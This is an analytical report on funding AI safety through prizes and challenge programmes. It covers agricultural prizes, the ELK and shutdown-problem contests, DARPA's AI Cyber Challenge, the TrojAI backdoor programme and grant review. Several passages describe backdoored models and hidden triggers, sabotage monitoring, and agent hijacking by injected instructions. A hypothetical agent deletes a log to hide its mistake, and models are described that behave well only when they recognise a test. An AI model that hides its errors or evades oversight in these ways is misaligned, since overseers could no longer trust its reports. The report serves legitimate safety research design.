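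This example assumes that the teams judge their own chances correctly and have $1 million to risk. A funder can reduce the amount teams must risk by paying part of the cost in advance. In Amazon's 2025 contest on safe AI coding, each team received $250,000 in sponsorship, plus computing credits, and the winners got more, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Cambridge Digital Minds' *Inter-AI Morality Prize*, open until May 2027, offers $20,000 for first place and follow-on funding, which helps winners continue their work but doesn't help teams start.

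### Medals, money and farm machinery

Some of the best evidence on prizes comes from English farming. From 1839 to 1939 the Royal Agricultural Society of England offered money and medals for better farm machinery. It announced the prizes a year ahead, and its engineers tested the entries, for example by measuring how hard horses had to pull each plough and by trying out reapers on working farms. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) matched 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards to British patents.

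A simple comparison could mislead, because the society might have offered prizes in fields that were already advancing quickly. From 1856 to 1872, however, it followed a fixed three-year rotation: tillage and drainage, then growing and harvesting, then preparing crops for market and for feeding cattle. The rotation did not depend on how fast a field was advancing, so extra patents in a field's prize year are reasonable evidence that the prizes worked.

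| Change in the prizes on offer | Entrants, 1839–1939 | Patents, 1856–1872 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as much money | Up 7% | Up less than 1% |
| One more medal of any kind | Up 12% | Up 8% |
| One more gold medal | Up 53% | Up 12% to 16% |

The patent results hold only for the rotation years. Over the whole century, Brunt and colleagues found no measurable effect. The gold medal estimates are also based on very few cases, since the society announced only 16 in the years studied. The medals' estimated effect on entry shrinks and is no longer statistically clear after adjusting for the cash prizes that the society often offered alongside them.

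Inventors may also have moved from other work, or held back an invention until their field was eligible for a prize. The working paper found no sign that prizes made inventors switch fields, but could not rule out delays. In the published article, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012) concluded that redirected effort explained part of the gain.

Doubling the number of cash prizes while keeping their average value the same brought 23% more entrants, whereas larger prizes brought slightly fewer. The average prize covered about a third of the price of one machine. Winners gained mainly from advertising the society's approval, which farmers had reason to trust because engineers had tested the machine. By contrast, the European Seal of Excellence showed only that reviewers had liked a proposal, and it did little for firms seeking investment.

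A safety researcher has no machines to sell, so a medal would have to lead to jobs, grants or a better reputation. A new prize also lacks prestige. Replying to OscarD's essay, one reader suggested that prestige would be the main attraction of an annual AI safety award, and another answered that money can help establish that prestige.

Testing cost far more than the prizes. An 1878 estimate put the cost of the trials at £2,000 a year, while the society awarded only about £13,000 in cash, at 1871 prices, across all 91 shows with full records, or about £143 a show. In 1877 the judges withheld a gold medal for a sheaf-binding machine because no entry worked well enough, and the next year they awarded it to an improved machine. A funder of AI safety prizes should also reserve the right to withhold a prize when no entry is good enough.

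*Prestige and Profit*, a study of several thousand prizes offered by the Royal Society of Arts between 1750 and 1850, is less favourable to prizes. It finds that inventors of commercially valuable things usually took out patents and ignored the prizes. The society at first refused to reward patented inventions, so inventors had to choose. This is less of a problem for AI safety, because a theorem about shutting down an AI agent has little market value and nobody would patent it. The researcher's main alternative to a prize is a salary from a frontier lab.

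The modern X Prize for suborbital spaceflight also suggests that prize money is only part of the attraction. Brunt and colleagues report that 26 teams together spent more than $100 million to win $10 million. If the teams had equal chances, each could expect to win about $385,000 on average, but the average team spent about $3.8 million. The teams must have wanted something else, such as fame or a place in a future space industry, or have greatly overestimated their chances. Some might have built spacecraft anyway, so the prize may not have caused all of the spending.

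### Four prizes for AI safety

Four contests between 2022 and 2025 offered outsiders prizes for solving or measuring safety problems. The figures below come from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), the organisers of the AI Alignment Awards, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*.

| Prize | Money on offer | Entries | Money awarded | Average per entry |
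|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) | $5,000 to $50,000 per winning proposal | 197 | $274,000 for 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions | $1,400 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize | $250,000 | 99 | $55,000 for 11 prizes | $560 |
| AI Alignment Awards | Up to $100,000 | 118 | About $66,000 for 7 prizes and 5 honourable mentions | $560 |
| SafeBench | $250,000 | Nearly 100 | $250,000 for 8 prizes | $2,500 |

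The last column shows what an entrant with average chances could expect to win. That amount would pay a skilled researcher for a few days at most, so the money alone could not have justified months of work. Most serious entrants must have had a salary, a grant or another reason to do the research.

The Inverse Scaling Prize had the most objective test. Entrants had to submit tasks that language models do worse on as they get larger. In one winning task, a model has to write a phrase that starts like a famous quotation but ends differently. Larger models tend to rely more on what they have memorised and complete the original quotation instead.

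Each entrant supplied at least 300 examples of a task and explained why the task mattered. The organisers then tested the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting the quirks of one public model. They also paid people to check the answers. Eleven entries won $5,000 each, but none was good enough for the $20,000 or $100,000 prizes.

Many of these findings did not hold in later models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that performance on six of the 11 winning tasks fell as models grew, then recovered in still larger ones. Adding one worked example to the prompt removed the steady decline on all the tasks. Researchers still learned from the contest that a trend in smaller models may reverse in larger ones, but a funder that had paid $100,000 for a lasting weakness would have been disappointed.

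The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of alignment, set a harder problem in the ELK contest. Suppose an AI system predicts what a security camera will show, and a thief hacks the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond, then steals the diamond. The system may represent internally that the diamond is gone, yet answer questions as a person watching the screen would. ARC wanted a training method that would make the system's answers match what it represents internally.

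Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* could reward progress on an unsolved problem because it did not require a full solution. A proposal had to offer a method that survived every counterexample ARC had already described, so that ARC's researchers would need a new one to break it. The researchers still had to study each proposal. They admitted that their standards were slightly inconsistent, and they had no time to correct mistakes.

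The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had offered up to $50,000, but the largest award was $20,000. David Dalrymple, who later directed Safeguarded AI, received $5,000 for a proposal he had already made. Most entries explored approaches ARC had already considered, though several contained ideas that were new to it. ARC later described a different open problem as central to its approach, which was how to formalise treating quantities as unrelated until there is evidence of a connection. The contest therefore did not settle the question it posed, though ARC had also meant it to help newcomers understand that question.

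The AI Alignment Awards set two questions, according to the organisers' announcement. One was how to prevent or detect "goal misgeneralization", in which an AI system stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The other was how to design an advanced system that lets people shut it down. Open Philanthropy recommended a $75,000 grant for the shutdown contest.

Researchers judged the entries on their merits, without a numerical test. John Wentworth wrote that one $11,000 winner showed an unusually strong grasp of its topic but that its proposal "isn't particularly promising". The shutdown contest produced more definite results. Elliott Thornley won $16,000 for theorems showing that, under certain conditions, the more useful an agent is, the more situations there are in which it tries to cause or prevent its own shutdown. He also proposed training agents to have no preference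 about when they are shut down. Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for proving that no agent can meet two attractive conditions without having circular preferences.

The shutdown problem was still open in 2026. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, Harms (2026) announced $48,000 in awards for research on making AI systems accept correction, after giving out $27,000 in July. He was the only judge and did not consider any of the past year's papers a huge leap. These awards reward finished research, so they can encourage new work only if researchers expect more of them. For this reason, Harms hopes to make them regular and predictable.

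The SafeBench competition offered prizes for benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems. Judges scored them on how clearly they assessed safety, how much good would come from AI systems doing better on them, and how easy they were to use. Three benchmarks won $50,000 each and five won $20,000 each. One of the top winners, Cybench, tests hacking ability with 40 professional-level tasks. By the time of the award, the British and American AI safety institutes and Anthropic had used it to evaluate frontier models.

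Such uptake is a good sign of quality but weak evidence that the prize caused the work. The rules in the Center for AI Safety's *$250K in Prizes* allowed already published papers, provided they came out after the contest opened. Another top winner, AgentDojo, tests whether hidden instructions in data can hijack an AI agent. Invariant Labs, which developed it with ETH Zurich, had presented it at a major conference months before the award. A funder that wants new work could ask applicants to register a short plan before they begin, then compare what registered teams and other researchers produce.

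### Public prizes in 2025 and 2026

The largest recent public prize for AI safety came from Japan. The GENIAC-PRIZE, run by the economy ministry (METI) and NEDO, the national technology funding agency, had a safety theme in its first year. Entrants had to identify a risk from generative AI and develop a way to reduce it. NEDO listed the top three prizes as ¥70 million, ¥50 million and ¥30 million, about $1 million in all. Judges considered whether the entrant's evaluation method was sound and how widely the work could spread.

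The whole contest offered about ¥800 million across four themes and in March 2026 chose 42 winners from more than 200 applications, according to Washinmura (2026). That is at most ¥4 million (about $25,000) per application, ten times the SafeBench average. Prizes this large can cover a real share of a company's costs. But the government did not keep safety as a regular theme. METI (2026) puts the next edition at about ¥1 billion in prizes and computing, and NEDO (2026) lists one contest on labour shortages in essential services and another for students building AI for physical machines.

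Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* offered $171,800 in March and April 2025 to people who could make AI agents misbehave. The UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind funded the prizes, and experts from the UK institute and its US counterpart judged the results. A successful attack is easier to recognise than a good theory of alignment, although judges must still decide whether the agent broke a rule.

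ARIA is preparing a much larger contest, the Scaling Trust Arena, in which AI agents will run small businesses while other teams try to attack them. ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026) promises a prize pool of several million pounds, open to entrants from any country. The results could matter for AI security, but ARIA does not consider this an AI safety programme and has warned applicants for its research funding that proposals too focused on safety will be at a disadvantage.

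A US bill introduced in February 2026 would have the NSF offer prizes of at least $1 million for AI challenges. Senator Booker's office (2026) lists cybersecurity and explainability among the possible topics, and the NSF would have to set targets and success metrics for each. Setting them is manageable for finding software flaws, but an explainability metric such as whether users find an explanation convincing could reward a model for persuasive falsehoods.

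### Goals a funder can check

A funder can make entries on some safety problems easier to judge by setting problems whose answer it already knows. OscarD describes a $50,000 contest by the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in which entrants had to find a trigger that the organisers had hidden in a model. Because the organisers knew the trigger, they could recognise a correct entry at once. However, a planted trigger has the same weakness as the planted aims in a stage-gate test.

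Monitoring suits a prize for the same reason. A funder could train a strong model to sabotage some of its tasks, then offer $500,000 for a weaker model that catches 95% of the sabotage while stopping no more than 1% of honest work. The funder would have to keep the test cases secret and limit the computing power. OscarD is more hopeful about hardware, such as a device that lets a data centre run existing models but not train new ones. Engineers could specify the device's cost and performance in detail, and the prize could even be a promise to buy a set number. He doubts that anyone can yet write such a detailed specification for alignment as a whole.

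Mathematical proofs are the extreme case of prize entries that are easy to check. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026. He had found the proof with the company's AI model Claude, and he released it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines and that the communities certified it the next day after several independent checks. No panel could have read that much in a day, so a prize judged by a proof checker could attract thousands of entries without needing many more judges.

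The proof assistant Lean can check whether a proof establishes a statement, but not whether the statement is worth proving. Mathematicians agreed long ago on what the Riemann hypothesis means, but safety is harder to define formally. Suppose a funder offers $1 million for an agent with a proof that it never takes any action on a list of harmful ones. An agent that does nothing would win. If the funder also requires useful work, an agent that persuades a person to do the harm would still qualify. Excluding that agent requires a formal definition of causing harm through other people, which is much harder to write than a list of forbidden actions.

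A proof checker could confirm that Thornley's theorems follow from their assumptions about an agent's preferences, but somebody would still have to show that a particular language model has such preferences. The model's behaviour may not be consistent enough for the theorems to apply.

Prizes for formal proofs are more practical for the ordinary software around a model. For example, a funder could ask for a sandbox with a proof that no program inside it can open a network connection. The proof would rest on assumptions about the processor and would not stop an employee from giving the agent a password. Even so, the sandbox would make a real system safer without requiring anyone to formalise the model's aims.

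Before offering $1 million, the funder could publish a draft of the formal statement and pay $10,000 for each loophole found. It would open the main prize only after experts had searched for several months without finding a new loophole. This would take time, but it would cost far less than paying the full prize for a useless proof.

### When the entrants use AI

AI makes attempts cheaper, so a prize attracts more of them. If an attempt costs $100,000, a $1 million prize is worth pursuing only with at least a 10% chance of winning. If an AI system can make an attempt for $500, a chance of one in 2,000 is enough. If every attempt were equally likely to win, the prize would therefore attract up to 2,000 attempts instead of ten.

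Paying experts to judge 2,000 entries would cost $900,000, nearly as much as the prize, if each entry took three hours at $150 an hour. Even a few hundred entries take a lot of work to judge. Durner, who entered OpenAI's contest to find flaws in its open-weight model gpt-oss, reports that it drew more than 600 submissions and that jurors from frontier labs volunteered their time. AI can help with the judging, but entrants may learn to write what an AI judge rewards.

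To deter frivolous entries, the Royal Agricultural Society charged non-members a fee and returned it if the machine was new, whether or not it worked. A safety funder could similarly ask for a $500 deposit and return it for every serious attempt. This would double the cost of a careless AI entry but leave a careful newcomer no worse off, as long as the funder waived the deposit for people who could not afford it.

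Falling costs also make it hard to set the size of a prize. A sum that seems right for two years of human work may go to someone who runs a new model over a weekend. The funder could start the prize at $20,000 and add $20,000 each month, up to $500,000. A team that waited for a larger prize would risk losing to a rival, so it would have a reason to claim the money soon after the prize covered its costs. A rising prize works poorly when only one team can solve the problem, because that team can safely wait for the maximum.

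Frontier labs have the strongest models and may use them before anyone else can, so they could win many open prizes without needing the money. This does not matter if the funder only wants the result. A funder that also wants to bring new people into the field could exclude lab employees, as OscarD suggests, and give other entrants computing credits. Either way, the funder should spend a few thousand dollars having the best available models attempt the problem before launching the prize. If one of them succeeds, the funder can publish the solution and use the prize money for a harder problem.

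## Running a challenge programme: the AI Cyber Challenge

From 2023 to 2025, DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition to build AI systems that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. It combined features of a staged grant and a prize, because DARPA paid the finalists before the final. DARPA also planted flaws in real software so that it could check the entries against known answers.

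### From 42 teams to seven

The competition covered open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Hospitals, banks and power companies depend on it, but many open-source projects have few people and little money for security.

Forty-two teams entered the semifinal in August 2024. The best seven received $2 million each and a year to improve their systems. In the final, in August 2025, Team Atlanta won $4 million, the New York security firm Trail of Bits won $3 million, and Theori, a team of American and South Korean researchers, won $1.5 million. DARPA (2024) put the total prize money at $29.5 million, which includes $7 million given to small businesses early in the competition to help them take part.

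The semifinal was a stage gate that used a scored test instead of a panel of reviewers. Finalists kept their $2 million however badly they did afterwards. Lacrosse came last in the final with 9.6 points, against 392.8 for Team Atlanta. But the payments let small teams carry on, and DARPA got seven quite different designs for its money. One team relied mainly on established testing tools, while another left most decisions to language models.

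DARPA also used the semifinal to test its rules. A team got credit for repairing a flaw only if its system had first produced an input that triggered it, which penalised systems that were better at repair than at detection. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers corrected this in the final by testing every patch against triggering inputs from all the teams. They also held three unscored practice rounds. A safety funder writing a new kind of test will probably make similar mistakes, and should find them before large sums depend on the scores.

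Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave the finalists $350,000 in credits for their models, or $50,000 per team (DARPA, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense*, 2025). Microsoft and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) provided expert advice. In the scored round, each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

The seven teams had to release their systems as open source in return for prize money. Without that condition, DARPA would have paid them to develop private products.

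### Known answers and a scoring rule

The organisers wrote new flaws into real programs. One flaw in curl, a tool for transferring data over the internet, let an input overrun the memory set aside for it. Because the organisers knew where each flaw was and how to trigger it, they had ground truth, a known correct answer to score entries against. They modelled most of the flaws on old ones but did not copy them, since a language model might have memorised a published flaw and its repair.

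The final had 63 planted flaws in 48 scored challenges. Some challenges covered a whole program and others only a recent change to it. Eight contained no planted flaw at all, so any flaw a system found there had to be real. Teams could earn points in four ways:

| What the system submitted | Points for one flaw |
|---|---|
| An input that triggers the flaw | Up to 2 |
| A patch that removes it and leaves the program working | Up to 6 |
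| A correct verdict on a report from a code-scanning tool | Up to 1 |
| A statement of which inputs, patches and reports concern the same flaw | Up to 7 gained or lost |

The points reflect how much work each result saves the people who maintain the software. A patch earns three times as many points as an input that triggers a vulnerability, and teams lose points for wrongly linking findings because someone would waste time on the error.

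The first three kinds of submission lost value steadily, down to half at the deadline. The organisers then multiplied a team's score on each challenge by

1 − (1 − *r*)⁴,

where *r* is the share of its submissions that were accurate. Suppose a system submits a triggering input at once, for 2 points, and a patch halfway through, for 4.5. Correctly linking the two earns half their sum, or 3.25, for a total of 9.75. If only half of the system's submissions on that challenge were accurate, the multiplier is 0.9375 and the total falls to 9.14. If the link is wrong, the system gets just 3.25 points even before the multiplier.

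The judges could assess detection more reliably than repair because they knew which flaws had been planted. Zhang and colleagues ran two simple patching agents on the same flaws, then had experts read the patches that passed every automatic test. Between 38% and 46% of those patches were still wrong. Some stopped an infinite loop by adding an arbitrary limit without fixing the cause, and one made an image program produce the wrong colours. Reading the patches took about one person-week per agent. Any challenge that pays for repairs needs to budget for expert review.

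### The results of the final

The seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. DARpA first reported these results as 77% and 61%, based on a total of 70 planted flaws, and later as 86% and 68%, after the competition's administrator corrected the total to 63. Some research papers still repeat the older figures. The 68% is a share of all 63 flaws, although DARPA describes it as a share of the flaws that teams identified. Teams patched 80% of the flaws they found.

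In the semifinal, teams had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, also reports that the average time to patch a flaw fell from two hours to 45 minutes. It is impossible to say how much of this improvement was due to the prize money, because the AI companies released better models during the year, DARPA had eliminated the weaker teams, and the two rounds used different tests.

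The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time of the awards, with patches for 11. All 11 patches were for Java programs, and none of the six real flaws in C programs was patched. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws and 12 patches. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that an outside security firm could reproduce 27 real issues. The later counts are probably higher because experts had had more time to examine the teams' submissions.

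### What separated the winners from the rest

Team Atlanta scored nearly 80% more than second-placed Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between teams to whether their systems kept running. The final lasted about 143 hours, and nobody could repair an entry during it. Trail of Bits and Theori both stopped scoring partway through, most likely after a challenge that was based on the network tool Wireshark and needed about a terabyte of disk space. 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-highest score for finding flaws but lost most of its points for patches because of a bug in the software that submitted them.

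Trail of Bits took second place, finishing 8.7 points ahead of Theori and winning $1.5 million more. Theori would have finished ahead without the accuracy multiplier, which lowered its score by 16.3 points.

Many of the flaws were fairly easy to find or fix. Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 using only fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until it crashes. A simple patching agent correctly repaired 31, and Anthropic's general coding agent, Claude Code, repaired 33. These were laboratory tests with the triggering inputs supplied, so they were easier than the contest. Even so, a system that reliably applied only such techniques could have finished in the top three. The more advanced systems solved some flaws that the basic techniques missed, especially where an input had to follow complicated rules.

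Several people who wrote this analysis competed in the contest or helped run it. They had access to the full competition database and the teams' code, but they also had reputations at stake. Their main conclusion is more believable because it is unflattering to the winners' research.

DARPA had reason to reward reliability, because it matters in a security product. But a funder that wants to know which research idea works best could be misled, because a good method will score badly if the system running it crashes. The funder could provide a shared platform that handles storage, model access and submissions, so that teams supply only the method. It should also record enough of what each system does to explain a failure afterwards, which DARPA's monitoring often could not do.

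### Why $152 was not the price of a repair

DARPA announced that the final had cost about $152 per completed task. In Carney's award slides, a success is a triggering input, a patch, a verdict on a report or a correct set of links, and total spending on computing and language models is $359,000. At $152 each, that implies about 2,360 successes. But the results in Zhang and colleagues' analysis add up to only about 430 correct submissions, excluding duplicates, so DARPA's average probably includes duplicates. Lacrosse's system broke down and produced more than 1,200 inputs for a single flaw, which could account for half of the 2,360.

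The $152 also leaves out the prizes. The table compares the running costs with the $29.5 million in prize money.

| Result | Costs included | Number | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, as DARPA counted it | $359,000 running costs | About 2,360 | $152 |
| Correct submission, without duplicates | $359,000 running costs | About 430 | About $830 |
| Planted flaw patched | $359,000 running costs | 43 | $8,300 |
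| Planted flaw patched | $29.5 million prizes | 43 | $686,000 |
| Real flaw found | $29.5 million prizes | 18 | $1.6 million |
| Real flaw patched | $29.5 million prizes | 11 | $2.7 million |

Even the larger figures underestimate the public cost, since they exclude DARPA's staff and the work of building the challenges. Woeste puts the prize money at $30.5 million, which would raise those figures by another 3%.

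DARPA was paying for tools, however, and each new use of a tool spreads the cost further. A hospital can use the running cost to judge whether a system is worth using, but a government deciding whether to fund another contest also needs to count the prizes. The prize money would fall to $10,000 per real flaw after the tools had found about 3,000, counting only flaws that nobody would otherwise have found in time.

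### Paying for real repairs

After the final, DARPA and its partner, the health research agency ARPA-H, offered finalists another $1.4 million, up to $200,000 per team, for using their systems on real software. When this round ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and DARPA had paid out $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

That is $10,000 per flaw, far less than in the final, because the tools already existed. Adding this round to the original competition gives 101 real flaws for $30.3 million, or about $300,000 each. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a limit of $10,000 per project. This is hard to reconcile with the total, since $830,000 would require at least 83 payments. Perhaps several teams received money for the same project, or the limit applied to each flaw.

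Maintainers, the people who look after a project, did not always want to fix the real flaws found in the contest. Woeste explains that a security firm, Ada Logics, reproduced each finding before anyone reported it. Some had already been fixed, and others did not count as security problems under the project's own rules. For example, the maintainers of Apache POI, which reads office documents, warn users to expect any kind of error when it processes a file, so they have little interest in an input that merely causes an error.

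In OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), project manager Jeff Diecks recalls that some maintainers thought it too aggressive for a team to introduce itself with an AI-written patch for their code. The teams discussed reporting the flaw first and attaching the patch as a suggestion. Maintainers of the printing system CUPS welcomed the reports and patches they received.

Companies that run critical infrastructure have been slower to take up the tools. Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that it had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some companies did not see how the tools would work on their equipment, and others could not get permission to use them. Trail of Bits has had more success working with the US health department on medical devices.

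### Open code that outsiders could not run

All seven finalists published their code, as the rules required, but more than six months later hardly anyone outside the original teams could use it. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, traced this to how the teams had built their systems for the contest. Every system depended on a cloud set-up that DARPA shut down after the final. Team Atlanta's system needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. Each team had also written its own software for the same routine jobs, such as limiting spending on language models, and the best parts of different systems were hard to combine.

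Chin and colleagues, some of whom had worked on Team Atlanta's system, built a common platform and moved that system's main flaw-finding parts onto a single machine. Each part took between one and just over four person-days to move. The resulting setup found ten new bugs in eight projects, with a language-model budget of $50 per project. Maintainers had fixed three of the bugs when the paper came out. The platform has since gained components from every finalist.

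DARPA could have required the few days' work, which is little compared with a $2 million payment. A safety funder could hold back a tenth of each prize until an outside group has installed the entry on an ordinary machine and used it on a new problem. If the entry were a monitor for AI agents, the group would run it on a model and tasks that its developers had never seen.

### How far general models have overtaken the entries

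General coding agents soon matched specialised designs at repairing software flaws. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of system on 19 of the contest's Java flaws. Claude Code, a general agent, repaired 16, while the best specialised design repaired 13. However, Claude Code used far more computing. Xu and colleagues also rebuilt the specialised designs for the experiment, so they did not test the finalists' systems directly.

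By late 2026 the results were much larger. In a single run, an automated process described in OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* confirmed and wrote patches for 948 flaws in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The run cost $1.2 million at OpenAI's prices for using its models, or about $1,270 per flaw. In DARPA's final, running costs came to about $5,000 for each distinct flaw found, planted or real. The comparison is rough because the software examined was different, OpenAI's figure excludes the cost of developing the model, and DARPA's $152 excludes the prizes.

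Other users now get results without building a specialised system. Muncaster (2026) reports in *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* that British government departments found hundreds of flaws by testing their software with frontier models. On the attacking side, Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network.

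AI systems still repair software flaws less reliably than they find them. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six complicated real flaws. The models seldom fixed one completely without changing how the program behaved. Companies have since released stronger models, but the mistakes resemble those in the contest, where a patch could pass every test without fixing the cause of the flaw.

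The finalists' systems therefore had a short lead. Their developers argue that open tools remain cheaper for organisations with little money, and DARPA still sees some value in the finalists' systems. Business Wire's *DARPA Selects Xint.io to Research Source Code Vulnerabilities in Critical Messaging Applications* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency chose Theori's system, Xint, to examine messaging software used by the military. OpenAI's process also follows the same broad steps as the contest entries: finding a flaw, confirming it and patching it. It is unknown whether OpenAI's process would have arrived later without the contest, since AI companies had their own reasons to develop such tools.

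Trying the best models on the problem before launch is not enough for a two-year contest. The funder could also enter the best general agent as an unpaid contestant in every round and give prizes only to teams that beat it.

### Planting faults in AI models

A funder can also create ground truth for alignment research by training faults into models. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, did this on a large scale in its TrojAI programme. A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger. For example, an image model might recognise stop signs correctly but read one with a yellow sticker as a speed limit sign. Research teams had to tell models with trojans from clean ones, and the programme's testers knew which were which.

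The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) counts the programme's sets of test models among its main contributions, because other researchers adopted them as a standard. In its later stages, the programme focused more on making trojans harmless, and it concluded that defenders should not rely on a single method. Detecting and removing trojans were both still difficult when the programme ended.

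The method carries over less well from software to alignment because a planted fault in a model may differ greatly from a natural one. Writing past the end of a program's memory is the same flaw whether a programmer introduced it by mistake or a DARPA contractor planted it. But a model trained in a laboratory to pursue a hidden aim may represent that aim quite differently from a model that acquired one by accident.

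Planting can also leave traces. Researchers usually give a model a hidden aim through extra training, and a detector may learn to recognise the training instead of the aim. DARPA's contest had a crude version of this problem, because a few of the planted flaws were backdoors marked with a "flag" label, and an agent could repair them by deleting the marked code. Suppose a detector catches 90 of 100 planted aims, 60 from traces of the extra training and 30 from signs of the aim. If aims that arise naturally produce the same signs but no traces, the detector will catch only 30 in 100.

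A funder can check for this by giving the clean models a similar amount of harmless extra training. It can also have several groups plant faults in different ways and keep one group's models out of the practice set. A detector that does much worse on those models has probably learned how the other groups planted their faults.

Natural faults may also have no trigger. For example, a model might tend to hide its mistakes from whoever checks its work, more in some situations than others. Experts could disagree about whether such a model counts as faulty, whereas a trojan is present or absent by design. Organisers also cannot plant a kind of fault that nobody has thought of.

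Test sets also tend to contain a far higher share of faulty models than the real world does. Suppose a detector catches 90% of faulty models and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If half of 1,000 test models are faulty, it raises 475 alarms, of which 450 are right. If only ten of 1,000 real models are faulty, it raises about 59 alarms, of which only nine are right. A detector could therefore score well in the contest even though most of its alarms in real use would be false and developers would soon learn to ignore it.

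Even in software, success with planted flaws was an uncertain guide to later work on real ones. The finalists had to change their systems to look for real flaws. Woeste credits the fourth-placed team, All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain, with finding 62 flaws in real projects since the contest, 36 of them already patched. The winner, Team Atlanta, has found 25 with its new platform. The contest ranking would not have predicted this difference, but the teams may have put in very different amounts of effort, so it does not show that the fourth-placed system was better.

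The triggering input may be the most useful idea for alignment researchers to borrow, because it can prove that a fault exists even if nobody planted it. A funder could pay for reproducible misbehaviour in models that companies have already released. For instance, a team might submit a task in which an agent deletes a log to hide its own mistake in 30 of 100 runs, without being told to. Judges could check the result by repeating the runs and counting the deletions. This method would still miss misbehaviour in a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

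Judges could score repairs in a similar way, but they would need new tasks. An agent trained to leave that particular log alone may still hide mistakes elsewhere, much as some patches blocked one route to a flaw and left others open.

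## Choosing among applicants

A prize or challenge programme can pick winners by testing what they have built, but a grant funder has to choose before the work is done and usually relies on one of four procedures.

| Procedure | Steps | Time and cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel review | Several experts score each proposal, a panel discusses the scores, and the funder pays down the ranking | Two months or more, and many hours of expert time | Near-random choices among good proposals |
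| Programme manager | One person looks for teams, takes advice and decides | Weeks, mostly of the manager's own time | Every grant shares the manager's blind spots |
| Nomination or regranting | Trusted experts name candidates, or receive a budget to give away themselves | Weeks, with few proposals to read | Misses people the experts don't know |
| Partial lottery | Reviewers remove unsound proposals, and the funder draws winners from the rest | Shorter reviews and no full ranking | Passes over outstanding proposals that reviewers could have recognised |

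### How far reviewers agree

At the NIH, up to three reviewers read each application and give it a preliminary score. The panel usually drops the weakest 40% to 50% without discussion, debates the rest and then scores them anonymously. The agency mostly funds applications in order of score until the money runs out.

Reviewing applications takes a lot of expert time. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) allows three hours for each review of a conference paper. At that rate, reviewing each of the Alignment Project's 800 applications three times would take 7,200 hours, or 3.6 working years. Reviewing only the 101 shortlisted proposals would take about 900 hours. The UK AI Security Institute planned eight to ten weeks between the deadline and the final decisions.

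Elizabeth Pier and colleagues copied the NIH process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. Reviewers of the same application did not agree on how good it was, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*. Each reviewer gave worse scores to applications in which they found more weaknesses, but reviewers differed on how much a given number of weaknesses should lower the score.

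Larger studies find weak agreement rather than none. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from the applications themselves, was between 0.18 and 0.29. If one review has reliability *ρ*, the average of *k* independent reviews has reliability

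*kρ* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*).

If a single review has a reliability (*ρ*) of 0.2, the average score from three reviews has a reliability of 0.43, from six 0.60, and from twelve 0.75, the usual threshold for "good". Few funders can obtain twelve reviews per application. Training the harshest and most lenient reviewers would not help much, because Hesselberg and colleagues traced only 3% of the variation in disagreement to stable differences between reviewers.

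Discussion brings members of a review panel into closer agreement, but may not bring them closer to what another panel would decide. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, put agreement between individual reviewers at 0.08, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After discussion, agreement was 0.67 within panels but still about zero between panels judging the same applications.

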